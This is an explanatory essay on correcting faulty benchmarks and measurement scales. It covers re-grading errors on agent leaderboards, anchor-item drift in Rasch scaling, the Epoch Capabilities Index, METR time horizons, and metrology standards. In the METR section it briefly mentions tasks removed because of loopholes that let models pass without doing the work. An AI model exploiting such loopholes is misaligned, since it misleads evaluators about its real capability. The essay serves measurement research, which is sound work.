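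WorkBench also shows why analysts should check for related items before they calculate a standard error. Its tasks come from 69 templates, with ten tasks each, and a single mistake about line breaks made a faithful copy fail all ten tasks that asked for an email. Ten gains from fixing one mistake are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, so analysts should use a clustered standard error, which adds up the score differences within each template and treats the totals as the data.

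### How re-grading can go wrong

Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, audited two public leaderboards from their published files, without running any model. One belongs to τ²-bench, in which an agent deals with simulated customers of an airline, a telephone company and a bank. Its software includes a command for re-grading saved conversations. Liu applied different releases of the software to the same files:

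| Domain | What had changed | Effect of re-grading |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | Corrections to the grader, announced with a warning that scores were not comparable | Scores only rose; Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth |
| Airline | Criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks, listed without such a warning | 77 of 800 simulations flipped, in both directions; scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points |
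| Telecom | The software misread four older files | Four scores fell by 59 to 82 points |

The telecom scores are wrong because the command did not detect that the four files were recorded in "solo mode", in which the agent can use the customer's tools as well as its own. It checked for one particular agent's name, but the files came from a closely related agent with a different name. It therefore replayed their actions without the customer's tools, and every action that needed one failed. The command printed a warning for each failure but still produced a score. One file's score fell from 99% to 17%. Another solo-mode file, recorded under the expected name, kept its original score.

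The airline changes were deliberate. Nearly 10% of the simulations changed result, but most of these changes don't show in the average because gains and losses partly cancel. No model's score moved by more than 7 points, though the order of GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed.

The other leaderboard, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) run by Princeton researchers, tests models on the airline tasks of the original TAU-bench with different scaffolds, the software that lets a model take actions. HAL's Generalist scaffold trailed the specialised Tool-Calling scaffold by 13 points on the 41 tasks that involve the customer database. The grader runs only when an episode formally ends, for example when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist often sent a closing message and quit before that could happen, and HAL recorded those ungraded episodes as failures. The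 grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51% of the Generalist's.

Liu graded the missing episodes by the benchmark's own rule, and the Generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap. Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent passes as long as it leaves the database unchanged, so it is weaker evidence of ability than it seems. But accuracy also rose from 28% to 33% on tasks that require a change, and in 23 of the previously ungraded episodes the agent had made the correct change.

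HAL's archive is also unsafe to re-grade as it stands. The grader checks an episode by carrying out the correct actions itself, and the software saved these in the same list as the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools, but the list contained the whole correct solution. HAL had also counted costs twice in 70 of 134 runs. For example, one run listed at $149.98 had cost $74.99.

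Liu reported the HAL errors on 3 September 2026. On 7 October a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three and added notices to the leaderboard. The notices describe the Generalist's scores as a lower bound that readers should not compare directly with Tool-Calling's. The scores, costs and archived records are unchanged. By 3 November the maintainers of τ²-bench had neither replied nor approved a volunteer's fix for the telecom fault. Liu's first report also needed correcting because it had counted 73 graded episodes as ungraded.

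If the grader is an AI model, replacing it changes the measurement too. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a grader from another model family ranked the agents in the same order but gave scores about 11.5 points higher. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared successive versions of models that mark essays. All five updates changed how severely the model marked, but not in a consistent direction. During the study, a provider restricted access to one of the older models. Maintainers who lose a grader this way have to re-grade every stored response with its successor or start a new series of scores.

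### What to publish with a revision

The old version should stay available in the form that produced the old scores. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, each release freezes the tasks, code, test websites and system images, and corrections go into a new release. The maintainers tell readers to compare scores only within a release. HAL keeps the original airline test on its *τ-bench (airline, original)* page, with a notice that 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults and a link to a leaderboard for the other 26.

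Every score needs a version number that covers the test setup as well as the items. Epoch AI raised FrontierMath's version number in November 2025 when it gave models ten times as many tokens per problem, and again when it updated the underlying software. *EvEMTBench* (2026), which tests machine learning for protecting power grids, requires a new version for new labels, metrics or test splits, but not for additions that leave existing tests unchanged. Results that a revision doesn't affect keep their old version number.

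A change log should give the reason for each change and the treatment of old scores. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models on Australian clinical policy, has a good example. These are three of its entries, slightly shortened:

| Release | Change | Treatment of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (7 September 2026) | Nine items converted to forced choice | Re-ran all 25 models on those items |
| 1.3 (9 October 2026) | Two models added | Left existing scores as they were |
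| 1.4.1 (23 October 2026) | Key on acute rheumatic fever updated to the current guideline | Re-graded stored replies, without running any model |

If the items are secret, the log can list them by number. It should also include withdrawn results. For example, HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page has a dated note about a third scaffold, which HAL removed because the scaffold's built-in examples included test items.

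The last thing to publish is a table of old and new results for every model, with gains and losses in separate columns, like the one for RuleArena Tax. It should show whether each new score comes from re-grading or a re-run, and how much of the test the grader marked. Epoch AI reports this last figure when something goes wrong. For example, it notes beside Grok 4's score of 2% on Tier 4 that 8 of the 48 attempts had technical errors, most of which would have counted as failures. Item-by-item marks are worth releasing too. The tax correction narrowed Haiku's lead over Gemma by ten cases, but nobody can calculate a standard error for that change from the totals, because they don't show whether both models gained on the same cases.

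Notices on a website don't reach people who have already downloaded the data. Liu suggests including a machine-readable file in the archive that lists known errors, the records they affect and the rule for correcting them.

### Who decides, and what it costs

Usually a benchmark's maintainers decide what to change, and whoever runs a leaderboard decides which version to display. HAL could add warnings to its airline scores, but the fault that mixed the grader's actions with the agent's is in TAU-bench's code, which belongs to another group. When maintainers don't respond, outsiders can publish a revision under a different name, as Xiao and Cai did with their corrected keys and graders. Whoever decides should settle the rules for re-running before seeing the new scores.

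A small team can do much of this. A change log is a text file, and free version-control software can preserve old versions. Re-grading needs little computing power unless the grader is itself an AI model. Liu's whole audit took a few days. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that runs paired tests and calculates the intervals. A team can also check its setup against a published result. Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests from the British government, lists its own τ²-bench scores beside the official ones. GPT-5 scores 58.0% on the airline tasks in Inspect Evals and 62.5% on the official leaderboard, a difference smaller than the standard error of 7.1 points.

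Re-running costs more than re-grading, but the cost can be modest if the changes are limited. For release 1.2, AusClinBench's maintainers had to repeat nine items for 25 models, or 225 model-item pairs instead of the full test's 3,550. Styles and Miller, two independent researchers, ran 24 models on all 690 WorkBench tasks. Their cost estimates, which they describe as upper bounds, total about $1,300.

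Small teams can save money in other ways, but they should not discard model responses. Text costs almost nothing to store, and responses can't be regenerated once a model has been withdrawn.

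## Correcting a scale when its anchor items are wrong

Re-grading and re-running are enough for comparing models on one version of one benchmark. To put results from different tests or years on a single scale, analysts also need anchor items, whose recorded difficulty they hold fixed. An error in an anchor item affects even models that answered it correctly.

### How shared items link two versions

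Testers call the simplest item-response formula, with ability θ and difficulty b, the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Rearranging it gives

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, so ability and difficulty are measured in the same unit, the logit. A model whose ability is one logit above an item's difficulty has a 73% chance of getting the item right.

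Since only the difference θ − b matters, analysts who fit the formula to a new version of a test get a scale with its own arbitrary zero. Items that appear in both versions show how far apart the two zeros are. An unchanged item should be equally hard in both, so any gap between its two difficulties comes from the zeros. Analysts average the gap over the shared items:

conversion = mean old difficulty − mean new difficulty

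Analysts then add the conversion to every ability and difficulty on the new scale. If the two scales also differ in unit size, they have to multiply these values by a factor first. *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions* (2026), a simulation study from Saarland University, compares five ways of estimating the factor and the conversion and finds that the choice of method matters little.

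Analysts can also hold the anchor items at their old difficulties and fit the new data around them. According to *Equating/Linking with Anchors* (2004), this lets testers apply a pass mark from one test to another without changing it. The accuracy of the pass mark then depends on the quality of the anchors.

### One wrong key among five anchors

Suppose two versions of a benchmark share five items. The zero of the new scale is 0.2 logits lower, so an unchanged item's difficulty is 0.2 logits higher on it. The fifth item had a wrong answer key in the old version, which made it look hard. After the maintainers corrected the key for the new version, the item was 2 logits easier.

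| Anchor | Old difficulty | New difficulty | Old minus new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| 5 (key corrected) | 1.0 | −0.8 | +1.8 |
| Mean of all five | 0.0 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Mean of the first four | −0.25 | −0.05 | −0.2 |

The correct conversion subtracts 0.2 logits from every new ability. Analysts who use all five anchors add 0.2, so every model ends up 0.4 logits too high. In general, an error of D logits in one of k anchors moves the whole scale by D/k, which here is 2/5, or 0.4. With 20 anchors, the same wrong key would move it by only 0.1.

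The error shifts every model on the new version by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same and a leaderboard wouldn't reveal it. It does affect comparisons with older models and with thresholds. If safeguards apply from an ability of 2.0, a model whose true ability is 1.7 is estimated at 2.1 and gets safeguards it doesn't need. If the new version had introduced the wrong key instead, the scale would shift the other way, and a model with a true ability of 2.3 would be estimated at 1.9 and not get the safeguards it needs.

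The maintainers were right to correct the key, but it is a mistake to keep using the difficulty that analysts estimated with the wrong key. The item can still count towards scores, and analysts can use the other four anchors to convert its difficulty of −0.8 on the new scale to −1.0 on the old. If the maintainers kept the old responses, they can also re-grade them with the correct key and re-estimate the old difficulty. The item can then serve as an anchor again.

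### Finding the anchors that moved

Analysts often don't know in advance which anchor is wrong, so they look for one that disagrees with the rest. *How much item drift is too much?* (O'Neill, Peabody and colleagues, 2013) defines an anchor's displacement as the difference between its fixed difficulty and the difficulty the new data would give it. In the example, after the +0.2 conversion, the faulty anchor is 1.6 logits easier than its recorded value and each sound anchor is 0.4 logits harder.

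Testers have commonly used a limit of about half a logit. One argument for this is that most difficulties lie between −2.5 and +2.5, so half a logit is a tenth of the range. The American Board of Family Medicine, which certifies doctors, uses 0.6 and typically flags 10 to 25% of its anchors. In the example, a limit of 0.6 would flag only the fifth anchor. But if that anchor's difficulty had dropped by 3 logits instead of 2, the scale would have moved by 0.6, and the same limit would have flagged all five.

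To avoid this, analysts remove the anchor with the largest displacement, recalculate the conversion from the others, and repeat until no anchor is over the limit. Here, removing one anchor brings the displacement of the other four to zero. With few test-takers, some displacement is due to chance, so analysts can also divide each anchor's displacement by its standard error to test whether it is larger than chance would explain.

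Another common check is the robust z:

z = (d − median of all d) / (0.74 × interquartile range of all d)

where d is an anchor's old difficulty minus its new one. The interquartile range is the spread of the middle half of the values, and the factor of 0.74 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. In practice, the sound anchors never agree exactly. Suppose the differences are −0.1, −0.2, −0.2, −0.3 and +1.8. The median is −0.2 and the interquartile range is 0.1, so the faulty anchor has a z of 27 and no sound anchor is beyond 1.4 in either direction.

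An ordinary z, which uses the mean and standard deviation, is only 1.8 for the faulty anchor because that anchor inflates the standard deviation. With five anchors, an ordinary z can't exceed 1.79 however wrong one of them is, so the usual limit of 1.96 would never flag anything. The robust z, however, flags trivial differences when the sound anchors agree closely, so it makes sense to also require a displacement of about half a logit.

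Neither statistic explains why an item changed. O'Neill and colleagues imagine a medical exam that asks the same question about HIV in 1986 and 1992. The question would have tested obscure immunology in the first year and current affairs in the second. A benchmark item may similarly get easier because someone corrected its key, its solution got into training data, or developers made models better at that kind of problem. In the last case, the item may be measuring real progress. *Remove or Keep* (Chen, 2013) cites earlier warnings that removing such items introduces a new error.

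### What removal costs

In a simulation, researchers know every item's true difficulty and can check whether removing drifted anchors helps. Chen simulated two years of a school test in which three or eight of the shared items drifted. Dropping the drifted items gave better estimates of ability when both years were fitted together. Drift mattered little for two other methods: fixing the shared items at their old values, and matching the expected scores on the two versions. *Examining the Impact of Drifted Polytomous Anchor Items on Test Characteristic Curve* (Li, 2012) simulated drift in partial-credit items and found that excluding the drifted items generally improved the results.

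Chen's largest change in difficulty was 0.4 logits. Correcting the key in the example changed an item's difficulty by five times as much, so the finding that drift hardly matters may not apply to wrong keys.

Li also points out that removing anchors can leave a set that no longer resembles the test. Suppose a benchmark is half algebra and half geometry, with five anchors from each. A new generation of models is one logit better at geometry and no better at algebra, so its average gain is 0.5 logits. If the maintainers drop four geometry anchors because their keys were wrong, the remaining six show an average gain of only 1/6, or 0.17. The link therefore understates the gain by two-thirds, even though every remaining anchor is sound. The maintainers could avoid this by re-estimating the four items' old difficulties from stored responses, or by choosing other geometry items that both versions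 share.

The numbers of anchors and test-takers also matter. The Saarland study cites an older comparison in which sets of 10 to 30 anchors worked well and a set of five did not. In the study's own simulations, samples of fewer than 100 test-takers gave inadequate estimates. This is a serious limitation for AI benchmarks, since AusClinBench has results for only 25 models and *WorkBench Revisited* for 24. Models from the same developer also tend to make similar mistakes, so results from 25 models provide less information than results from 25 unrelated people.

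Clauser (2015), of the American Board of Internal Medicine, objects that the usual screening methods have no objective criterion for excluding an anchor, so the decision rests on judgement or relative rules. He proposes choosing the anchors that minimise the estimated error in test-takers' abilities. Part of the decision is simpler for mislabelled items, because once experts have confirmed that an item's answer key was wrong, its old difficulty is invalid even if its displacement is under the limit. Maintainers then need the statistics mainly to decide which items experts should read and what to do with items whose difficulty changed for no visible reason.

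### When every anchor moves together

All these checks compare anchors with each other, so they can't detect an error that the anchors share. Suppose a change in the test software makes all five anchors 0.4 logits harder. Each difference becomes −0.6, and so does the conversion. Every displacement is then zero, so the checks find no error, although the scale places every model 0.4 logits too low.

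No statistic computed from the responses can show whether every item became harder by 0.4 or every model became weaker by 0.4, because the formula predicts the same answers in either case. Telling the two apart takes outside evidence, such as a record of what changed in the procedure or an experiment in which the same models take the items under both conditions.

Even an error that only some anchors share can defeat the screening. Suppose the same fault makes three of five anchors 2 logits harder. The faulty anchors then have a displacement of 0.8 logits from the average conversion, while the two sound ones have 1.2, so repeated removal discards the sound anchors and keeps the faulty ones. The robust z flags none of the five, because the gap between the two groups widens the interquartile range. This could happen in a benchmark if several anchors use the same faulty grader, like the one in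 LegalBench that deleted decimal points from tax amounts.

### The reading scores of 1986

American testers ran into this problem with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a survey that tracks what schoolchildren know. Its 1986 results suggested that 9- and 17-year-olds read substantially worse than in 1984, while 13-year-olds had improved slightly. Rothman (1988) reports in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* that this was apparently the first such anomaly in the survey's 18-year history and that it delayed the results by at least four months.

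The technical report *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) examined several possible causes. It ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control "beyond any reasonable doubt". It could not rule out changes to the assessment process, and concluded that nobody could estimate their effect from the existing data. The process had changed between assessments, so either a harder test or weaker readers could have produced the same scores.

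A panel of outside experts was more confident. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that most members attributed the drop to changes in the test's design and administration. One member, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, objected that the declines were real.

NAEP tested students again in 1988 to find out, and *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) analysed the results. According to Rothman's summary of the report, *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (1990), average reading proficiency fell slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and was back at its 1984 level by 1988. Most of the apparent drop probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986. Zwick (1992) also attributes the drop partly to changes in the order and context of the items. Because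 a slight decline remained, Chall's view could be partly right. NAEP still declined to publish the 1986 results.

The case shows that an anchor can fail even when its question and key are both sound. A child who answers a question easily at the start of a booklet may not reach it at the end. Language models can also be sensitive to context, such as the instructions before a question, and maintainers often change that context in the same release that corrects wrong keys.

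Zwick and colleagues recommended that new items count towards long-term trends only after they have appeared in two consecutive assessments. This is more useful than their maxim, "When measuring change, do not change the measure", which would forbid any correction if taken literally. NAEP came to run a separate long-term assessment alongside its main one. Benchmark maintainers can get a similar overlap by running a few models on both the old and the new setup before retiring the old one.

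### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines each model's benchmark scores into one number. It covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. It uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which treats a whole benchmark much as the Rasch model treats an item. Each benchmark has a difficulty, and also a slope that sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates both from the results of many models on overlapping sets of benchmarks and does not fix any benchmark's difficulty in advance.

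Two models fix the scale instead. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. If c is a model's raw capability from the fit, then

ECI = 130 + 20 × (c − c of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (c of GPT-5 − c of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

An error in one of these two models' scores therefore affects every other model's score. Suppose the raw capabilities are 0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2 for GPT-5 and 3 for a newer model, which gives the newer model an ECI of 160. If a correction to a benchmark that only GPT-5 took, of the latter two, raises GPT-5's raw capability to 2.2, GPT-5 stays at 150 by definition, while the newer model falls to 157.3 although none of its scores changed. A model at 170 would fall further, to 166.4. With two anchors, a mistake stretches or squeezes the scale, so the errors are largest far from the anchors, where the newest models are.

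Epoch AI's *Methodology* states that the two anchor models have no uncertainty, and that the intervals for other models describe their position relative to the anchors. This follows from using the anchors to fix the scale, and doesn't mean that anyone knows GPT-5's capability exactly.

When FrontierMath was corrected, Epoch AI kept the old and new versions in the index as separate entries, each with its own difficulty. If a model has scores on both, only the new one counts. If it has only an old score, Epoch AI divides that score by the share of sound problems, using error rates of 43% for Tiers 1 to 3 and 40% for Tier 4. The 40% matches the 19 faulty Tier 4 problems as a share of the 48 private ones, rather than of all 50.

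This rescaling removes the false ceiling, but it assumes that no model passes a faulty problem. Suppose a model solves 60% of the sound problems and passes 10% of the faulty ones. It scores 0.57 × 60 + 0.43 × 10 = 38.5%, which Epoch AI's method would rescale to 67.5%. If every model gained in the same way, the fit could offset much of the error by estimating a slightly lower difficulty for the old version, but it couldn't if only one model had memorised the faulty keys.

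Epoch AI refits all the models together whenever it adds data, so a model's ECI can change slightly even if its own scores have not. Epoch AI also says it may revisit the two calibration points, though the plan stated in the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* was to try to keep them. Keeping them does not guarantee the same scale. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an independent version, pins the same two models at 130 and 150 but gets different values for others, because it uses different benchmarks and treats each level of reasoning effort as a separate test-taker. Anyone who quotes an ECI value, or sets a threshold in ECI points, should therefore record the date of the fit.

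### Human task times as anchors

One of the 59 inputs to the index is itself a scale with anchors. METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own, publishes time horizons for leading models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is a slope fitted separately for each model. Apart from the slope, this is the Rasch model with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. Ordinary Rasch analysis estimates the difficulties from the test-takers' answers, but METR sets them from human completion times and holds them fixed, so every task is an anchor.

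In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says it times tasks by paying skilled professionals to attempt them and taking the geometric mean of their successful times. If it has no reliable time for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check. METR thinks its figures probably overestimate how long an expert needs, because the people it hires know less about the context than someone who does such work every day.

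An overestimate common to all tasks would be undetectable from the models' results. If every label were twice as long as it should be, every time horizon would also double, and the curves would fit exactly as well. The rate of progress would stay the same, because all horizons would be scaled equally, but models would appear to cross any threshold set in hours too early. METR estimated in January 2026 that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, so models would appear to cross an eight-hour threshold about 131 days early.

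Individual labels are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of about 3 of the true time, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. On METR's figures, averaging four successful attempts at a task would narrow the factor for human attempts to about 1.6. The errors don't simply cancel out over the whole set, because the tasks with the longest labels tend to be ones with overestimated times.

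To estimate the effect of label noise, METR added more noise to the labels, measured how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR considers this result very uncertain and can't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0 to 60% for leading models. In a simpler check, capping every label at eight hours lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%.

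Less obviously, faulty short tasks can make a model look more capable of long tasks than it is. The formula predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a task that takes a human a few minutes. When the model does fail some, the fitted curve becomes flatter and reaches 50% at a longer task time. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. METR attributes these failures to models' occasional slips on easy tasks, but a broken grader on a five-minute task would have the same effect.

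### What Time Horizon 1.1 changed

The first version of the scale, from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), used 170 tasks. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR expanded the set to 228 by adding 73 tasks and removing 15. It also updated 53 tasks, of which 27 got a new definition, 13 a new human completion time and 13 both. The tasks it changed or removed generally had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work.

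METR could apply a new human time to stored results, since it changes only t in the formula. Rewritten tasks usually need new runs, and METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models from the first version, partly because some were no longer available. These are some of the results:

| Model | First version (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
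| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Older models' time horizons fell and newer models' rose, so the two versions differ by more than their zero point, and no single factor converts one to the other. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and accepts a small change in what it measures in return for a better set of tasks.

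METR also moved to different test software in the same release. Unlike NAEP in 1986, it ran some models on both systems. On the new tasks, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new, so the software explains little of the rise in o3's horizon. METR attributes the changes mainly to the tasks and to random variation between runs. It does not separate the effect of the 26 new human times from that of the added, removed and rewritten tasks. Refitting stored results with only the times changed would isolate the effect of the new times.

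To estimate the trend since 2019, METR combined the version 1.1 results with its original estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The doubling time was 196 days, the same as before. This match is weaker confirmation than it seems, because METR had not re-measured the three earliest models. If re-measuring them would have lowered their horizons, as it did GPT-4's, the combined trend slightly understates the rate of growth.

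Adding long tasks made the estimates more precise, but few of those tasks have measured times. The number of tasks that take a human eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, and METR has timed people on only five of the 31. The upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimate in the first version and 2.3 times in the new one. These intervals account for the choice of tasks but not for errors in the time labels.

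The results also depend on a handful of tasks. When METR left out the 15% of tasks that are public, most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of its advantage on the public tasks came from a few machine-learning problems that reward repeated optimisation. METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. Removing sound tasks changed the mix of skills tested, as in the algebra and geometry example.

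### The March 2026 fix

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model, a penalty on steep slopes that had made every fitted curve a little too flat. A strong AI model succeeds at most of METR's tasks, so a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

METR's March fix did not change any task, human time or model response. It needed no evidence about tasks, and METR could apply it to all its stored results at once, but it left every wrong time label in place. A label correction starts with evidence about a particular task, such as experts finishing it in one hour instead of eight, and its effect depends on how models did on that task. A developer who sees a horizon fall by 20% therefore needs to know which kind of correction caused it before deciding whether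 the tasks still need checking.

METR calls the results Time Horizon 1.1 both before and after the fix, so the name doesn't show whether a value predates it. The January table gives GPT-5 a horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes, but an FAQ answer on METR's tracker still uses about 2 hours 17 minutes, which is close to GPT-5's value in the first version of the scale. The tracker's update log records the fix and its date, so careful readers can work out which values came before it.

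## How measurement science replaces a faulty reference standard

Metrologists, who study measurement, have also had to correct faulty reference standards. One was a powder that slowly absorbed carbon dioxide from the air, and another was a set of metal weights that all got lighter together. Laboratories around the world had already issued results that depended on these standards, so metrologists had to deal with old data and certificates as well as the standards themselves.

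### Calibration and traceability

The *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, which the main international standards bodies publish jointly, defines calibration as comparing an instrument's readings with standards of known value, then using that comparison to turn later readings into results. It calls a result traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a stated reference. For example, a reading on a grocer's scale may be traceable through an inspector's weights to the national kilogram.

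Measurement uncertainty describes the spread of values one could reasonably give the thing measured, and each calibration in the chain adds to it. A reference material is a substance or object that is uniform and stable enough, in a specified property, for its intended use. The property can be a quantity or something without a magnitude, such as a colour or the correct answer to a multiple-choice question.

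### A carbon standard that absorbed air

Carbon has two stable isotopes, carbon-12 and the slightly heavier carbon-13. The ratio between them depends on where the carbon came from, so laboratories use it to study greenhouse gases and to check whether food is genuine. They report it as a delta value, usually in parts per thousand (‰):

δ = (sample's ratio / VPDB's ratio) − 1

A sample at −30‰ has a ratio 3% lower than that of VPDB, the zero point of the scale. VPDB has never existed as a physical material. Metrologists fixed the scale by assigning a value of exactly +1.95‰ to a real limestone, NBS 19.

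With only one fixed point, instruments can still stretch or compress the scale by different amounts. *New guidelines for δ13C measurements* (2006) therefore recommended a second fixed point, a lithium carbonate called LSVEC, with a value of exactly −46.6‰. Using two fixed points improved measurement consistency by 39 to 47%.

In 2015 an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) laboratory found that the delta values of individual units of LSVEC were rising because the powder was taking up carbon dioxide from the air. *USGS44, a new high-purity calcium carbonate reference material for δ13C measurements* (Qi, Moossen and colleagues, 2021) reports that LSVEC stored at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had changed in a similar way. The FIRMS Network's newsletter for forensic laboratories, *ISO-TOPICS* (2021), puts the variation at up to 0.35‰. Atmospheric scientists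 aim for an accuracy of 0.02‰.

Treating LSVEC's defined value as exact made the problem worse, because samples of the material can differ. *Stable Isotope Reference Materials and Scale Definitions* (Camin, Besic and colleagues, 2025) says that the scientists who set up the two-anchor scale did not allow for this variation or for LSVEC's instability. Every material they calibrated against it may therefore need a larger stated uncertainty. Slides on the website of the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) list LSVEC at −46.60 ± 0.00‰ in 2006 and ± 0.15‰ after the discovery.

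### Finding a replacement

The Commission on Isotopic Abundances and Atomic Weights (CIAAW) stopped recommending the reference material LSVEC in 2017, according to its page *Carbon Isotope Materials*. Until there was a replacement, laboratories were to use at least two other suitable reference materials of their choice.

Qi and colleagues prepared one candidate, USGS44, from 8 kilograms of calcium carbonate powder. They sieved and mixed it until it was uniform to within 0.02‰, then sealed it under vacuum. They assigned it a value of −42.21‰ on the two-anchor scale. They still had to use LSVEC for this, because no independent second anchor existed, so they took fresh portions from NIST's stock. Measurements that relied on NBS 19 alone gave −42.08‰ in one laboratory and −41.99‰ in another, a larger gap than expected from the stated uncertainties of 0.01‰ and 0.02‰.

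The IAEA made three more carbonates, IAEA-610 to IAEA-612, to go with IAEA-603, its replacement for NBS 19. Assonov (2020) pointed out that a laboratory with several reference materials can detect drift in any one of them. *How Well Do We Know VPDB* (Moossen, Steur and colleagues, 2025) describes a direct comparison of the three new carbonates and USGS44 by three laboratories. It reports −42.073 ± 0.015‰ for USGS44, which supports the first of the two earlier figures.

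LSVEC itself is still on sale. IAEA's *LSVEC* page offers it for calibrating measurements of lithium isotopes, which carbon dioxide doesn't affect.

### Converting the old values

When one of two anchors is wrong, the error grows with distance from the good one. Suppose laboratories set LSVEC to −46.60‰ when it should be −46.40‰. The error is zero at NBS 19 (+1.95‰) and 0.20‰ at LSVEC, which is 48.55‰ away. For a sample with a reported value of δ,

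error = 0.20 × (1.95 − δ) / 48.55

NBS 22, a reference oil, has an old value of −30.03‰, so the formula gives an error of 0.13‰.

Hélie, Adamowicz-Walczak and colleagues (2021), in *Discontinuity in the Realization of the Vienna Peedee Belemnite Carbon Isotope Ratio*, found this pattern when they measured existing reference materials against the four IAEA carbonates. They fitted a line that converts old values to new ones:

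new δ = −0.003 + 0.9957 × old δ

For the oil, this gives −29.90‰, close to the −29.87‰ they measured directly. The formula in the main text of their paper is missing a "1 +", so anyone who used it would convert −30.03‰ to +0.13‰. A note under the results table gives the correct formula, and working through the oil example reveals the error.

Drift may not explain the whole error. Qi and colleagues list an older LSVEC value of −46.48 ± 0.15‰, so the figure chosen in 2006 may have been slightly wrong from the start. The conversion corrects the average effect of both problems, but a laboratory can't use it to work out how far its own bottle had drifted on a particular day.

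The conversion also adds uncertainty. The uncertainties that Hélie and colleagues give for its two coefficients imply a standard uncertainty of about 0.016‰ for a sample at −30‰ and 0.027‰ for one at −45‰, near the value of natural methane. Because 0.027‰ is larger than the atmospheric scientists' target of 0.02‰, they would do better to remeasure any methane samples they have kept than to convert the old results.

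Camin and colleagues report that experts at an IAEA meeting in January 2024 chose to recognise both the two-anchor scale, as VPDB-LSVEC, and the one-anchor scale, as VPDB, rather than keep only one. Any future change to a fixed point will create a new scale that needs a new name. Laboratories should state which scale they use and the values of their reference materials, and never mix values from both scales in one calibration.

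The two-anchor scale can still be used without its second anchor because laboratories had already used the scale to assign values to other, stable materials. The choice between the scales matters most for samples far from zero. Reported differences range from 0.14 to 0.30‰ for samples around −45‰ and are negligible near zero.

### The kilogram weights that wore down together

Until May 2019, the kilogram was by definition the mass of one platinum-iridium cylinder, the international prototype, which the BIPM keeps near Paris. The BIPM rarely used the cylinder, to avoid wear. After 1992 it calibrated national standards with a set of working standards, which it checked against each other. It treated the ones that seemed most stable as correct and used them to adjust the rest.

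In 2014 the BIPM compared the working standards with the prototype again. Stock (2015), in *Calibration campaign in anticipation of the kg redefinition*, reports that all of them had become lighter since 1992, by between 18 and 88 micrograms. The BIPM had noticed that their masses were diverging, but not that all of them were falling. As a result, the masses it assigned in 2014 were 35 micrograms too high. This error was only 35 billionths of a kilogram, but it was five times the standard uncertainty the BIPM had estimated in 2013.

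Comparisons between countries also failed to reveal that the anchors had all moved together. The national institutes got their unit from the BIPM, so they could agree closely and still share much of its error. BIPM's *CCM.M-K4 Final Report* (2014) describes good agreement among the institutes and takes it as evidence that mass measurement had stayed uniform worldwide since 1992, though it also asks for more frequent calibrations and better knowledge of how standards age.

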